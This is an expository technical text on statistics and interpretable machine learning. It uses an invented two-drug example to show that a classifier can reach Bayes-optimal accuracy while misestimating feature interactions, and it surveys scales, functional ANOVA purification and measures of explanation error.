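# Training-sample size and the recovery of feature interactions in interpretable classifiers

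## Background: accuracy, the optimal classifier and feature interactions

An interpretable classifier is a prediction rule that a person can read directly, such as a short decision tree or a sum of plotted curves. People train these models partly to get predictions and partly to learn which features, and which combinations of features, bear on the outcome. The combinations are harder to check than the predictions, for which routine methods exist. A model trained on too few examples may show a combination that has no basis in reality, or miss a real one, while its predictions still appear accurate. How many examples it takes to get the combinations right is a problem in statistical learning theory and also in medical statistics, where researchers have long had to decide whether two exposures together do more than their separate effects would suggest.

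### Classifiers and accuracy

A classifier takes the features of a case, such as a patient's age or current prescriptions, and returns one of a fixed set of classes. When there are two classes, one is conventionally called positive, or 1, and the other negative, or 0. A learning algorithm builds the classifier from training examples, which are cases whose features and class are known. Test examples come from the same source but must not be used in training, because a flexible enough model can memorise its training examples, including any chance patterns, and score perfectly on them.

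Accuracy is the share of cases that a classifier labels correctly. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) defines it over the whole population, as one minus the probability that the prediction and the true class differ for a random case. A test set only estimates this figure. If the true accuracy is 67.5%, an estimate from 1,000 test examples has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so a score of 66% or 69% would not be unusual.

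Accuracy misleads when one class is rare. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) uses the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, 10.86% of whom died. A rule that predicts survival for every patient would be right 89% of the time on those records but useless to a hospital. The paper compares its models by AUC instead, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

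### Class probability and the optimal classifier

Cases with identical features can have different outcomes. For example, one patient may bleed while another of the same age on the same drugs does not. The class probability, η(x) = P(y = 1 | x), where y is the class, is the proportion of positives among all cases with feature values x. It depends on the population and the choice of features, whereas a model's probability is an estimate of it, and sometimes a poor one. Even a calibrated model, whose probabilities match the observed frequencies, can estimate η(x) poorly. In *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) point out that a model that assigns everyone the overall rate of positives is perfectly calibrated, though that rate may be far from η(x) for any particular patient.

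The optimal classifier, also known as the Bayes classifier, predicts 1 where η(x) is above one half and 0 where it is below. No other classifier using the same features has higher expected accuracy. At each x it is wrong with probability min(η(x), 1 − η(x)), and the average of this probability over the population is the Bayes error. When the features can take only finitely many combinations of values, the average is a weighted sum, which is the form *Algorithms and Hardness for Estimating Statistical Similarity* (2025) uses. The Bayes error is unavoidable with these features, but a further measurement that helped separate the patients who bleed from those who do not would lower it.

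The running example is an invented population of patients with two yes/no features. Let x1 = 1 mean that a patient takes drug A, x2 = 1 that the patient takes drug B, and class 1 that the patient has a certain side effect. Half the patients take drug A and, independently, half take drug B, so the four combinations are equally common.

| x1 | x2 | Share of patients | Class probability η | Optimal prediction | Chance the prediction is right | Log-odds of η |
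|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | −1.386 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.405 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.405 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.847 |

The optimal classifier is the rule "x1 or x2", which predicts the side effect for every patient on at least one drug. Its accuracy is (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.7)/4 = 67.5%, and the Bayes error is the remaining 32.5%. Since each of the four rows can receive a 0 or a 1, sixteen classifiers are possible, and the other fifteen do worse. Predicting the side effect for everyone gives 52.5%, "x1 and x2" gives 57.5%, and "x1" alone gives 62.5%. Neither more training data nor a more powerful learning algorithm can raise a model's accuracy above 67.5% on this problem.

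### Interpretable models in one line each

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, define an interpretable model as one that obeys domain-specific constraints that make it easier for people to understand. They contrast it with a black box, which is either too complicated for anyone to follow or kept secret by its owner, and warn that an explanation added to a black box afterwards can misdescribe it. For tabular data, the model must usually be sparse, with few terms or rules. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, lists the main families of interpretable model as decision trees, rule lists, scoring systems with whole-number points, generalized additive models and pattern-based classifiers.

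Several of these models add their terms on the log-odds scale. The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero at p = 0.5, positive above it and negative below. With two features, the models have the following forms.

| Model | Form |
|---|---|
| Logistic model with a product term | log-odds = b0 + b1·x1 + b2·x2 + b12·x1·x2 |
| Additive model | log-odds = b0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) |
| Pairwise additive model | log-odds = b0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + f12(x1, x2) |
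| Small decision tree | if x1 = 1, predict 1; otherwise, if x2 = 1, predict 1; otherwise predict 0 |
| Boolean rule | predict 1 if x1 = 1 or x2 = 1 |

The b's are numbers and the f's are functions that the algorithm learns from the training examples. A user of an additive model can plot each f as a curve and see how risk changes with that feature. Doctors already use sums of this kind, such as the intensive-care scores SAPS II and APACHE II, which *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* counts among additive models. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, added functions of two features, because a person can still read such a function as a heat map, and named the result GA2M. Its best-known version is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released in *InterpretML*,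 a free software package. Each function in an EBM works as a lookup table. The program finds the entry for the patient's value in each table, adds up the entries and converts the total into a prediction.

The tree and the Boolean rule in the table are the same classifier, which is optimal for the running example. As written, they return a class but no probability. A tree often also stores the share of positives in each leaf. In this tree, all patients on drug A fall into one leaf with a share of 0.65, so the difference between 0.6 for drug A alone and 0.7 for both drugs is lost.

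### Feature interactions

A feature interaction is a departure from additivity on a stated scale, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Smoking and asbestos are a standard example in epidemiology. *Bayesian estimation of the measurement of interactions in epidemiological studies* describes their joint effect on lung cancer as greater than the two individual effects combined. A high risk under a combination is not enough to establish an interaction. The "triple whammy", for example, is the joint use of anti-inflammatory painkillers, diuretics and a class of blood-pressure drugs. *Frequency and Profiles of Drug Combinations Constituting the Triple Whammy in Japan* cites a meta-analysis in which patients on all three had about 2.01 times the risk of acute kidney injury, but three drugs that each raised the risk a little, independently of one another, could produce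 the same figure.

Features that are multiplied in a formula do not always interact. Lou and colleagues give the example log(x1²·x3) + x2·x3. The first term equals 2·log(x1) + log(x3), a sum of one-feature functions, so x1 and x3 do not interact. The second term cannot be split this way, so x2 and x3 are the only pair that interacts.

In the running example, the log-odds column of the table gives the interaction directly. Among patients who do not take drug B, drug A raises the log-odds of the side effect from −1.386 to 0.405, a rise of 1.79. Among patients who do take drug B, it raises them from 0.405 to 0.847, a rise of only 0.44. The interaction is the difference between the two rises, which is the log-odds at (1,1), minus those at (1,0) and (0,1), plus those at (0,0):

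0.847 − 0.405 − 0.405 + (−1.386) ≈ −1.35

A logistic model that matches the four class probabilities exactly therefore has the form log-odds = −1.39 + 1.79·x1 + 1.79·x2 − 1.35·x1·x2.

Drug-safety analysts use the same calculation daily, working with odds, p/(1 − p), and their ratios. *Review of Statistical Methodologies for Detecting Drug–Drug Interactions Using Spontaneous Reporting Systems* (Noguchi, Tachi and Teramachi, 2019) includes a test for an interaction that divides the odds ratio for the two drugs together by the product of the odds ratios for each alone. Here each drug alone multiplies the odds of the side effect by 6, and both together multiply them by 9.33. The quotient is 9.33/36, or about 0.26, and its logarithm is −1.35 again. Without an interaction, the two drugs together would have multiplied the odds by 36, and the class probability for patients on both would have been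 0.9 instead of 0.7. These figures measure the interaction on the log-odds scale, and its size would be different on another scale.

The interaction of −1.35 is part of the true explanation, meaning the main effects and interactions of the true class probability. A learned model has its own explanation, made of its coefficients, curves or rules. If the model is interpretable, this explanation is faithful to the model, because it is the model, but it may not match the true explanation. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) made the same distinction in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*. They first defined an explanation of the optimal classifier from the true class probability, then turned to explaining the learned classifier because the true probability is unknown in practice.

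A pattern can match the true explanation without being causal. In the pneumonia records, patients with asthma died less often than others, and the pairwise additive model of Caruana and colleagues reproduced this pattern. Hospitals had usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk of death. A doctor who took the model's asthma term to mean that asthma protects people would have sent home patients at especially high risk. The true explanation describes how the outcome varies with the features in the population that supplied the data, under the care those patients received.

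### Accuracy and explanation as the sample grows

Clinicians act on interaction terms. Yang, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing hemorrhagic risks in combination therapy*, studied two kinds of cancer drug in reports of side effects to the US Food and Drug Administration: angiogenesis inhibitors, which block the growth of blood vessels, and immune checkpoint inhibitors, which help the immune system to attack a tumour. Bleeding featured in 1.5% of the reports on angiogenesis inhibitors alone, 0.9% on checkpoint inhibitors alone and 2.1% on the two together. Because reporting is voluntary, these shares are a poor guide to the risk for an average patient. The researchers fitted models with a product term and interpreted a positive coefficient as a risk beyond what the separate effects predict. They found a positive interaction and called for closer monitoring of patients on both drugs.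 The analysis covered more than 17 million reports, but only 45,092 concerned the combination and 928 of those involved bleeding, which limits the precision of the interaction estimate.

In the running example, a clinician who combined the two single-drug effects but overlooked the interaction would estimate the risk for a patient on both drugs at 90%, when it is actually 70%. This error could lead the clinician to withhold a useful treatment.

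The two questions are how accuracy and explanation error each change as the number of training examples grows, and why accuracy can reach its best value while explanation error is still large. Explanation error is the distance, by a stated measure, between the learned model's explanation and the true one. A plot of accuracy or explanation error against the number of training examples is a learning curve.

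In the running example, changing 0.7 to 0.9 for patients on both drugs removes the interaction, yet the optimal classifier is still "x1 or x2". *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) states the general point that the optimal classifier depends on where η(x) crosses one half. To predict as well as possible, an algorithm needs to place each of the four class probabilities on the correct side of one half, but it needs the probabilities themselves to get the interaction right.

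On real data, too, interactions can have little effect on measures of performance. When Caruana and colleagues added ten pair terms to their additive model of pneumonia risk, AUC on the test patients rose from 0.854 to 0.857. According to *Using tree-based ensemble methods to produce a population-based mortality risk score*, an EBM keeps pair terms only if they improve performance, so it could easily omit a real interaction with such a small effect on the score.

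More examples may not resolve this either. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) proves that when the true function contains an interaction, accurate models of different types can still differ in how much they attribute to each feature, and that neither finite samples nor randomness in training causes this difference. The proof does not quantify how the difference depends on the strength of the interaction. But it does mean that the form of the model has to be considered alongside the number of examples, since an additive model has no term that could represent the −1.35, however many patients it is trained on.

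## Defining the correct explanation and measuring distance from it

The interaction of −1.35 in the running example is correct only on the log-odds scale. The main effects of 1.79 also depend on the rule for dividing the log-odds between main effects and interaction. Anyone who scores a learned explanation has to choose a scale and a division rule, and decide whether the explanation should match the data or the fitted model. Unless these choices are specified, two people can score the same model differently without either making a mistake.

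### The scale

On the probability scale, drug A raises the risk of the side effect by 0.4 among patients who do not take drug B (from 0.2 to 0.6) and by 0.1 among patients who do (from 0.6 to 0.7), so the interaction is −0.3. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* writes this quantity as p11 − p10 − p01 + p00, where p11 is the rate with both treatments, p10 and p01 are the rates with only one, and p00 is the rate with neither. It also gives a risk-ratio version, p11·p00/(p10·p01), which equals 1 when there is no interaction. Here the ratio is 0.39, and its logarithm is −0.94.

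All three scales give the running example a negative interaction. Other populations are additive on one scale and not on another:

| p00 | p10 | p01 | p11 | Interaction in probability | In log-risk | In log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.30 | −0.94 | −1.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.59 | −0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.10 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.41 | 0 |

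An additive model on the probability scale would describe the second population perfectly, while a logistic model would need a product term. The reverse is true of the third population.

*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* points out that if two factors both cause an outcome, their effects must interact on the difference scale, the ratio scale or both. With no interaction on either scale, p11 would equal both p10 + p01 − p00 and p10·p01/p00. Then (p10 − p00)(p01 − p00) = 0, so one of the factors has no effect on its own. The last row of the table shows that this does not extend to probability and log-odds, which can both be free of interaction. *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) accordingly defines the absence of interaction separately for differences, log-risks and log-odds.

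A larger sample cannot show which outcome scale is right. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) simulates 1,000 cases in which the logarithm of the outcome is the sum of two features and noise. In these cases, a regression of the logarithm gives a product coefficient of −0.018 (p = 0.57), but a regression of the outcome itself gives a significant interaction. Both results are correct on their own scales, and more cases would only make each more certain.

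The choice of scale can change a public health decision. *Interpretation of interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) discusses a study that put the relative risk of lung cancer at 21.7 for smokers, 10.2 for people exposed to asbestos and 43.1 for people with both exposures. Multiplying the separate risks would predict 221, while adding the excess risks to the baseline of 1 would predict 30.9. The interaction is therefore strongly negative on the multiplicative scale and slightly positive, but not statistically significant, on the additive scale. The researchers wanted to know whether asbestos workers needed a special programme to help them stop smoking. The additive scale suits that question because it measures extra cases, and on that scale smoking adds about as much risk for asbestos workers as for anyone else.

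Berrington de González and Cox call an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive. The interaction in the running example is removable, since each drug raises the risk whether or not the patient takes the other. No transformation can remove an interaction that reverses the direction of an effect. In one of their examples, a type of hormone replacement therapy was associated with a higher risk of endometrial cancer in women of normal weight (relative risk 1.54) but a lower risk in obese women (0.67). They also warn against removing an interaction by moving to a scale that nobody can interpret. Log-odds is the obvious scale for a logistic or additive classifier because the model adds its terms on that scale, but a clinician who wants to know how many more patients will be harmed needs probabilities.

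### The decomposition rule

Even on a fixed scale, the same function can have several explanations. For any numbers α and β,

a + b·x1 + c·x2 + d·x1·x2 = (a − dαβ) + (b + dβ)·x1 + (c + dα)·x2 + d·(x1 − α)(x2 − β)

The two sides make identical predictions, but their main effects differ. In the running example, b is 1.79 and d is −1.35. With β = 0, the main effect of drug A is 1.79, which is its effect in patients who do not take drug B. With β = 1, it is 0.44, which is its effect in patients who take drug B. The main effect is 1.12 with β = 0.5 and about zero with β = 1.33.

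Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, show that the problem is worse when the interaction can be any table of values, as in a pairwise additive model. The apparently different interactions "x1 and x2" and "x1 or x2" each equal main effects plus a multiple of the same pattern, the exclusive or (XOR), which has one value when the two features agree and the opposite value when they differ. The two multiples are equal in size and opposite in sign.

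Their remedy is the functional ANOVA, a decomposition that allows only one answer. For two features it has the form

F(x1, x2) = f0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + f12(x1, x2)

with these conditions, where w(x1, x2) is the share of cases in each cell:

- for each value of x2, the sum over x1 of w(x1, x2)·f12(x1, x2) is zero;
- for each value of x1, the sum over x2 of w(x1, x2)·f12(x1, x2) is zero;
- f1 and f2 each have a weighted mean of zero.

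The conditions assign as much of the function as possible to the main effects, so f12 contains only what no sum of one-feature functions could express. They determine a unique decomposition unless the distribution is degenerate, for example when two features always take the same value.

Lengerich and colleagues compute this decomposition with a procedure they call purification. It subtracts the weighted mean from each row and column of a pair table and adds it to the matching main effect, so the model's predictions stay the same. In the running example, the extreme starting point is a model with all its log-odds in the pair table and no main effects.

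| Step | (0,0) | (0,1) | (1,0) | (1,1) | What leaves the pair table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −1.386 | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.847 | Nothing |
| Subtract the mean for each value of x1 | −0.896 | 0.896 | −0.221 | 0.221 | −0.490 and 0.626, to f1 |
| Subtract the mean for each value of x2 | −0.337 | 0.337 | 0.337 | −0.337 | −0.558 and 0.558, to f2 |

The values in f1 now have a mean of 0.068. Moving this mean to the intercept f0 leaves f1 with values of −0.558 and 0.558. Every row and column of the pair table averages zero, so the procedure stops. The main effect of each drug is a rise of 1.12, midway between 1.79 and 0.44. The interaction is an XOR pattern of height 0.337, and its four entries still combine to give −1.35.

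One pass was enough because the four cells have equal weight. With unequal weights, the procedure may need several passes, but Lengerich and colleagues prove that each pass at least halves the amount left to move.

The weights affect the answer as well as the speed. If only 10% of patients took drug B, still independently of drug A, the main effect of drug A would be 1.66 instead of 1.12, even though no class probability had changed. Lengerich and colleagues argue that the weights should come from the true population, so the true explanation depends on who the patients are as well as on how the drugs act. A researcher has to estimate those weights from a limited sample.

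On real data, purification changed how the models would be interpreted. In a boosted-tree model of Californian house prices, the latitude–longitude table placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean, and purification removed this artefact. In models of COMPAS, a reoffending score that US courts use in bail decisions, purification reversed the sign of many main effects. The explainable boosting machine needed less correction because it fits main effects first, but purification still altered its curve for blood urea nitrogen in a model of deaths in intensive care.

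The rule also matters when researchers generate synthetic data to test a learner. An earlier study had concluded that random forests, which average many decision trees, are poor at learning interactions between genetic variants. Lengerich and colleagues purified that study's data generators and found that the interaction was the same size in all four generators that had one, but the main effects were three times as large in the "synergistic" generator as in the "interaction only" generator. They interpreted this to mean that the forests did find interactions, but favoured those between features with strong main effects.

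### Truth about the data and truth about the model

An interpretable model is its own explanation, so only a comparison with the data can show whether it includes a spurious interaction or omits a real one. A black box needs a separate method to explain it, so an error in the explanation can come from the model, the method or both.

A network trained to 100% accuracy may use a different rule from the one that generated the labels. *AttributionLab* (2023) addresses this by designing the network as well as the data.

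The two kinds of truth call for different methods. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two versions of the Shapley value, which is a feature's average contribution to a prediction over all the orders in which the features could become known. The interventional version fills in the unknown features without regard to the known ones. The observational version fills them in with values that tend to occur alongside the known ones. Chen and colleagues trained a model of five-year mortality on 25,535 people and withheld body mass index from it. Body mass index had an interventional value of zero but a nonzero observational value, because it correlates with features the model uses.

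They then tried both versions on two tasks. For a model of loan default, they set each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average and measured how far the predicted log-odds of default fell. The interventional ranking produced a much larger fall, as expected when the aim is to explain the lender's model. For the second task, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 because it spread credit over correlated genes that the fitted model had dropped. The choice between versions is not always available. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) estimates attributions from the data and predictions alone, without access to the model, so its attributions can only be true to the data.

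Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, scores explanations of interactions at both levels. At the data level, Oh gives the explanation method the true function, so any error comes from the method. At the model level, Oh applies the method to a random forest, a boosted-tree model (XGBoost) or a neural network trained on 3,000 noisy rows. In both cases, the correct pairs are the features that interact in the true function, so the model-level scores combine the learner's errors with the method's. The eight scenarios use eight features, each uniform between 0 and 1.

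| Scenario | True function |
|---|---|
| Additive | x1 + 2·x2 + x3 − x4 |
| Pair | x1 + x2 + 5·x3·x4 |
| Suppressor | 2·x1 − 5·x1·x2 + x3 |
| Two pairs | 3·x1·x2 − 3·x3·x4 + x5 |
| XOR | exclusive or of x1 and x2, plus 0.5·x3 |
| Three-way | 10·x1·x2·x3 |
| Conditional | 4·x1·x2 if x5 > 0.5, otherwise x1 |
| Correlated | the pair function, with x1 and x3 correlated |

Oh's main measure is precision@k, the share of true pairs among the top k when all feature pairs are ranked by the strength of their interaction in a single prediction. Here k is the number of true pairs. Oh averages this score over the seven scenarios with an interaction for three methods, Oh's own CBFI and two derived from Shapley values.

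| Method | True function | Random forest | XGBoost | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBFI | 0.998 | 0.891 | 0.911 | 0.856 |
| k-SII | 1.000 | 0.944 | 0.943 | 0.948 |
| TreeSHAP-IQ | n/a | 0.906 | 0.912 | n/a |

The methods were almost perfect on the true functions, so most of the loss came from replacing those functions with fitted models. The methods also caused part of it, since they scored differently on the same models. In the additive scenario, where no interaction exists, CBFI found none in the true function but small ones in all three fitted models, the largest in the random forest. Every method got the sign of the interaction right in at least 96.8% of cases on every model. After averaging over predictions, all three methods ranked the true pairs first in every scenario.

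These conditions are favourable because the outcomes are numbers with little noise (a standard deviation of 0.05), whereas a yes/no outcome carries much less information per case. The results also cannot show how the errors shrink as the sample grows, since Oh used a single training size.

### Measures of explanation error

To compare measures, suppose the patients' records include a third yes/no feature, x3, which is yes when the record number is odd. Half the record numbers are odd, independently of the drugs and the side effect. The table gives the purified terms of the true log-odds and of an invented wrong model. Each feature is coded −1 for no and +1 for yes, and each interaction is the product of its two features.

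| Term | Truth | Wrong model |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| x2 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| x3 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 with x2 | −0.34 | +0.10 |
| x1 with x3 | 0 | 0.05 |
| x2 with x3 | 0 | 0 |

With an intercept of 0.30, the wrong model predicts the side effect exactly when a patient takes at least one drug, so it has the optimal accuracy of 67.5%. But in this model, the drugs together are worse than their separate effects would imply, when the opposite is true.

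In the formulas below, TP is the number of true pairs that the model includes, FP is the number of false pairs it includes, and FN is the number of true pairs it omits. The vector β holds the six true terms, and β̂ holds the six learned terms.

| Measure | Formula | Perfect score | Wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision over pairs | TP/(TP + FP) | 1 | 0.50 |
| Recall over pairs | TP/(TP + FN) | 1 | 1 |
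| F1 | 2·precision·recall/(precision + recall) | 1 | 0.67 |
| Precision@k | share of true pairs among the k strongest | 1 | 1 |
| Sign agreement | share of non-zero true terms with the right sign | 1 | 0.67 |
| Relative coefficient error | ‖β̂ − β‖/‖β‖ | 0 | 0.52 |
| Average shape distance | mean absolute gap between learned and true function, averaged over the six functions | 0 | 0.10 |
| Cosine distance | 1 − (β̂·β)/(‖β̂‖·‖β‖) | 0 | 0.14 |
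| Rank distance | 1 − rank correlation of the terms' absolute sizes | 0 | 0.06 |

Recall and precision@k are perfect because the model includes the right pair and ranks it first, and neither measure depends on the sign. Precision is only 0.50 because the model also includes a trivial term for x1 with x3. Ignoring terms smaller than 0.08 would raise precision to 1, so precision means little unless the cutoff is stated.

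The cosine and rank distances are small because the main effects dominate them. The average shape distance is small partly because two of the six functions are zero in both the correct explanation and the model. For just the interaction between the drugs, the sign agreement is zero and the relative error is 130%. These figures should be reported separately so that the main effects don't hide them.

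The relative coefficient error has the same form as a stability measure in *φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which compares coefficients from resampled data with the original estimates. Here the true coefficients replace the original estimates. Kim and colleagues also prove that a feature that acts only through its square can have the largest Shapley importance in a model and a linear coefficient of zero, so a correct importance ranking is no evidence that the signs are correct. For models with curves, the shape distance is more informative than a single coefficient, and later work on additive models relies on it.

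Researchers usually use cosine distance to compare attributions, the contributions of the terms to one prediction. In this example the distance is 0.14 for every patient, because changing the features flips the same signs in the true and learned attributions. However, many explanation methods give one score per feature and split each interaction equally between its two features. For a patient on both drugs with an odd record number, the cosine distance between the true and learned feature scores is only 0.006. An evaluation that used these scores would rate the incorrect model as almost perfect for that patient.

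Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, used both cosine and Euclidean distance on 2,000 synthetic models whose true contributions they could calculate. Unlike Euclidean distance, cosine distance ignores size, so it would be zero for a model with every term doubled. Two of the explanation methods they tested, LIME and MAPLE, swapped places in the ranking depending on the measure. Every method's error grew with the number of features and the number and order of the interactions.

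A method may find only part of an interaction among more than two features, which raises the question of partial credit. *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* (Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken, 2024) gives the example of a true interaction among age, sex, weight and height where a method finds only age, sex and weight. The method gets no credit if whole sets are scored, but it gets an F1 of 0.67 if pairs are scored, because it found three of the six true pairs and no false ones.

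Explanations with no interaction terms pose a related difficulty. Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, group the terms that share features and compare the sums within each group. A method could score well on this comparison by assigning the whole prediction to one large term, so they add an overlap score, the number of features two terms share divided by the number that appear in either. Separate terms for x1 and x2 would each score one half against a true interaction between the two features.

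Interactions with different logic can also have the same score when each is measured on a single prediction. Oh shows that the pairwise Shapley interaction is −0.25 both for "x1 or x2" when both features are high and for "x1 and x2" when only one is high. The two patterns have opposite signs over all the feature combinations, so comparing whole pair tables would tell them apart.

### Training, background and explanation samples

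Studies of Shapley values involve three samples. The researcher fits the model to the training sample, which is the only one of the three that affects what the model learns. The background sample supplies values for the features that the calculation treats as unknown. The explanation sample contains the cases whose predictions the researcher wants to explain, and averaging each feature's absolute Shapley values over these cases gives its overall importance.

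Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, measured the effect of background sample size alone. They trained a neural network to predict death in intensive care on 31,442 admissions and explained its predictions for another 13,476. They drew 100 background samples at each of several sizes, from 100 (the number the software's documentation suggests) to 1,000. Increasing the size from 100 to 1,000 cut the variance of the Shapley values for age by more than 90%. The exact order of the features stabilised more slowly. A score for matching neighbours in the ranking, which is 1 when rankings are identical, rose only from 0.43 to 0.64.

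In the running example with 100 background patients, the share on drug B has a standard error of 5 percentage points, which shifts the average effect of drug A by about 0.07 in log-odds. A larger background sample would reduce this noise but leave the wrong model's interaction at +0.10, because only new training data can change the model. A learning curve for explanation error should therefore vary the training sample and keep the other two large and fixed. The purification weights w should also be fixed, since re-estimating them at each training size would move the main effects even if the model had stopped changing.

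## Why optimal accuracy does not guarantee the correct explanation

The wrong model in the previous section gave the two drugs an interaction of the wrong sign and still reached the optimal accuracy of 67.5%. This can happen because accuracy depends only on the labels a model assigns. When two features nearly always agree, a model can also attribute an interaction to the wrong one and make almost the same predictions.

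### The cost of a wrong label

For a patient with features x, a classifier that predicts 1 is wrong with probability 1 − η(x), and a classifier that predicts 0 is wrong with probability η(x). These two probabilities differ by |2η(x) − 1|, and the optimal classifier f* always takes the smaller. Another classifier f therefore loses nothing where its label matches that of f*, and |2η(x) − 1| where it does not. Averaging over the population gives the excess error:

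error(f) − error(f*) = E[ |2η(X) − 1| · 1{f(X) ≠ f*(X)} ]

Here E is the population average, and 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, build their analysis on this formula. *Minimax convergence rates of a binary plug-in type classification procedure* (2026) applies it to cases whose features are entire random paths.

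In the running example, each group makes up a quarter of the patients. Mislabeling a group lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points for patients on neither drug, 5 for those on drug A alone, 5 for those on drug B alone and 10 for those on both. The rule "x1" mislabels only the patients on drug B alone, so its accuracy is 62.5%, 5 points below the maximum.

The model's probabilities do not appear in the formula. Raising a prediction from 0.51 to 0.99 leaves the accuracy unchanged but can completely alter the interaction. Audibert and Tsybakov also show that if a model predicts 1 when its estimated probability η̂(x) is at least one half, its excess error is at most twice the average of |η̂(x) − η(x)|. Good probabilities therefore guarantee good accuracy, but the converse does not hold.

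An estimate of η(x) produces a wrong label only if it misses η(x) by at least the distance from η(x) to one half. In the running example, these distances are 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, so a model whose four probabilities all differ from the true ones by less than 0.1 has the optimal accuracy, whatever its interaction. Because the true probabilities are separated from one half, accuracy can also improve faster than the estimated probabilities do as the sample grows.

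### An additive model with optimal accuracy

Suppose an analyst fits a logistic model with no product term to an unlimited number of patients from the running example. The fit minimises log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the class that occurred. At the minimum, the model reproduces the true share of positives among patients on each drug and in the whole population. If p now stands for the fitted probability for patients on one drug, the fitted probability must be 0.8 − p for patients on neither and 1.3 − p for patients on both. An interaction of zero then requires

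(0.8 − p)(1.3 − p) / ((0.2 + p)(p − 0.3)) = p² / (1 − p)²

The solution is p ≈ 0.529, and the fitted model is log-odds = −0.99 + 1.10·x1 + 1.10·x2. The table compares the fitted model with the true model, an invented model that has a positive interaction, and a model that predicts the overall rate for every patient.

| Model | Neither drug | One drug | Both drugs | Accuracy | Log loss (nats) | Interaction (log-odds) |
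|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.200 | 0.600 | 0.700 | 67.5% | 0.614 | −1.35 |
| Best additive fit | 0.271 | 0.529 | 0.771 | 67.5% | 0.626 | 0 |
| Invented model | 0.300 | 0.550 | 0.850 | 67.5% | 0.641 | +0.49 |
| Overall rate | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.525 | 52.5% | 0.692 | 0 |

The additive fit is wrong by 0.071 in every group, which is too little to change any label. But according to this model, adding drug B to drug A raises the risk by 24 percentage points, when the true rise is 10.

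Leaving out the interaction does increase log loss, but only by 0.012 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). Compared with predicting the overall rate for every patient, using both features reduces log loss by 0.078 nats, and the interaction accounts for about 15% of that reduction. On 1,000 test patients, the difference in log loss between the true model and the additive fit has a standard error of about 0.005. If both models are held fixed, the true one would therefore have the lower log loss in about 99 of 100 such test sets, although their accuracies would be identical on any test set.

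The population log loss is lowest only when the model's probabilities equal η(x) everywhere. But accuracy depends only on the predicted labels, so a model can have optimal accuracy with an interaction of any size and either sign.

### Naive Bayes and false independence

Naive Bayes is a simple classifier that depends on this tolerance for wrong probabilities. It estimates how common each feature value is within each class, then multiplies these estimates as if the features were independent within the class. On the log-odds scale the product becomes a sum, so naive Bayes is an additive model and cannot represent interactions between features.

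In the running example, 61.9% of patients with the side effect take drug A, compared with 36.8% of those without it, and the figures for drug B are the same. From these figures, naive Bayes estimates the probability of the side effect as 0.29 with neither drug, 0.53 with one and 0.76 with both. It wrongly assumes that the two drugs are taken independently within each group. Independence would imply that 38.3% of patients with the side effect take both drugs, but 33.3% do. Even so, naive Bayes predicts the more likely outcome for every drug combination, so its accuracy is 67.5%, the highest possible.

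Domingos and Pazzani (1997) proved in *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss* that naive Bayes is optimal for a case whenever it gives the higher score to the class that is truly more probable, however poor the scores are as probabilities. In one of their examples, naive Bayes estimates a class's probability as 0.99 when the true value is 0.51, but the decision is still optimal because that class is the more probable one.

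They also analyzed the case where one feature is an exact copy of another. Let p be the probability of the positive class given feature A, and q the probability given feature C, with the two classes equally common. The optimal rule predicts positive when q > 1 − p. If the data also include a copy of A, naive Bayes counts the evidence from A twice and predicts positive when q > (1 − p)²/(p² + (1 − p)²). For p = 0.6, the threshold for q falls from 0.40 to 0.31. Across all values of p and q between 0 and 1, the two rules disagree in just under 10% of cases, even though an exact copy violates the independence assumption about as severely as possible.

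Domingos and Pazzani also proved that naive Bayes is optimal for learning any noise-free rule of the form "A and B and …" or "A or B or …". The optimal rule in the running example, "x1 or x2", has the second form.

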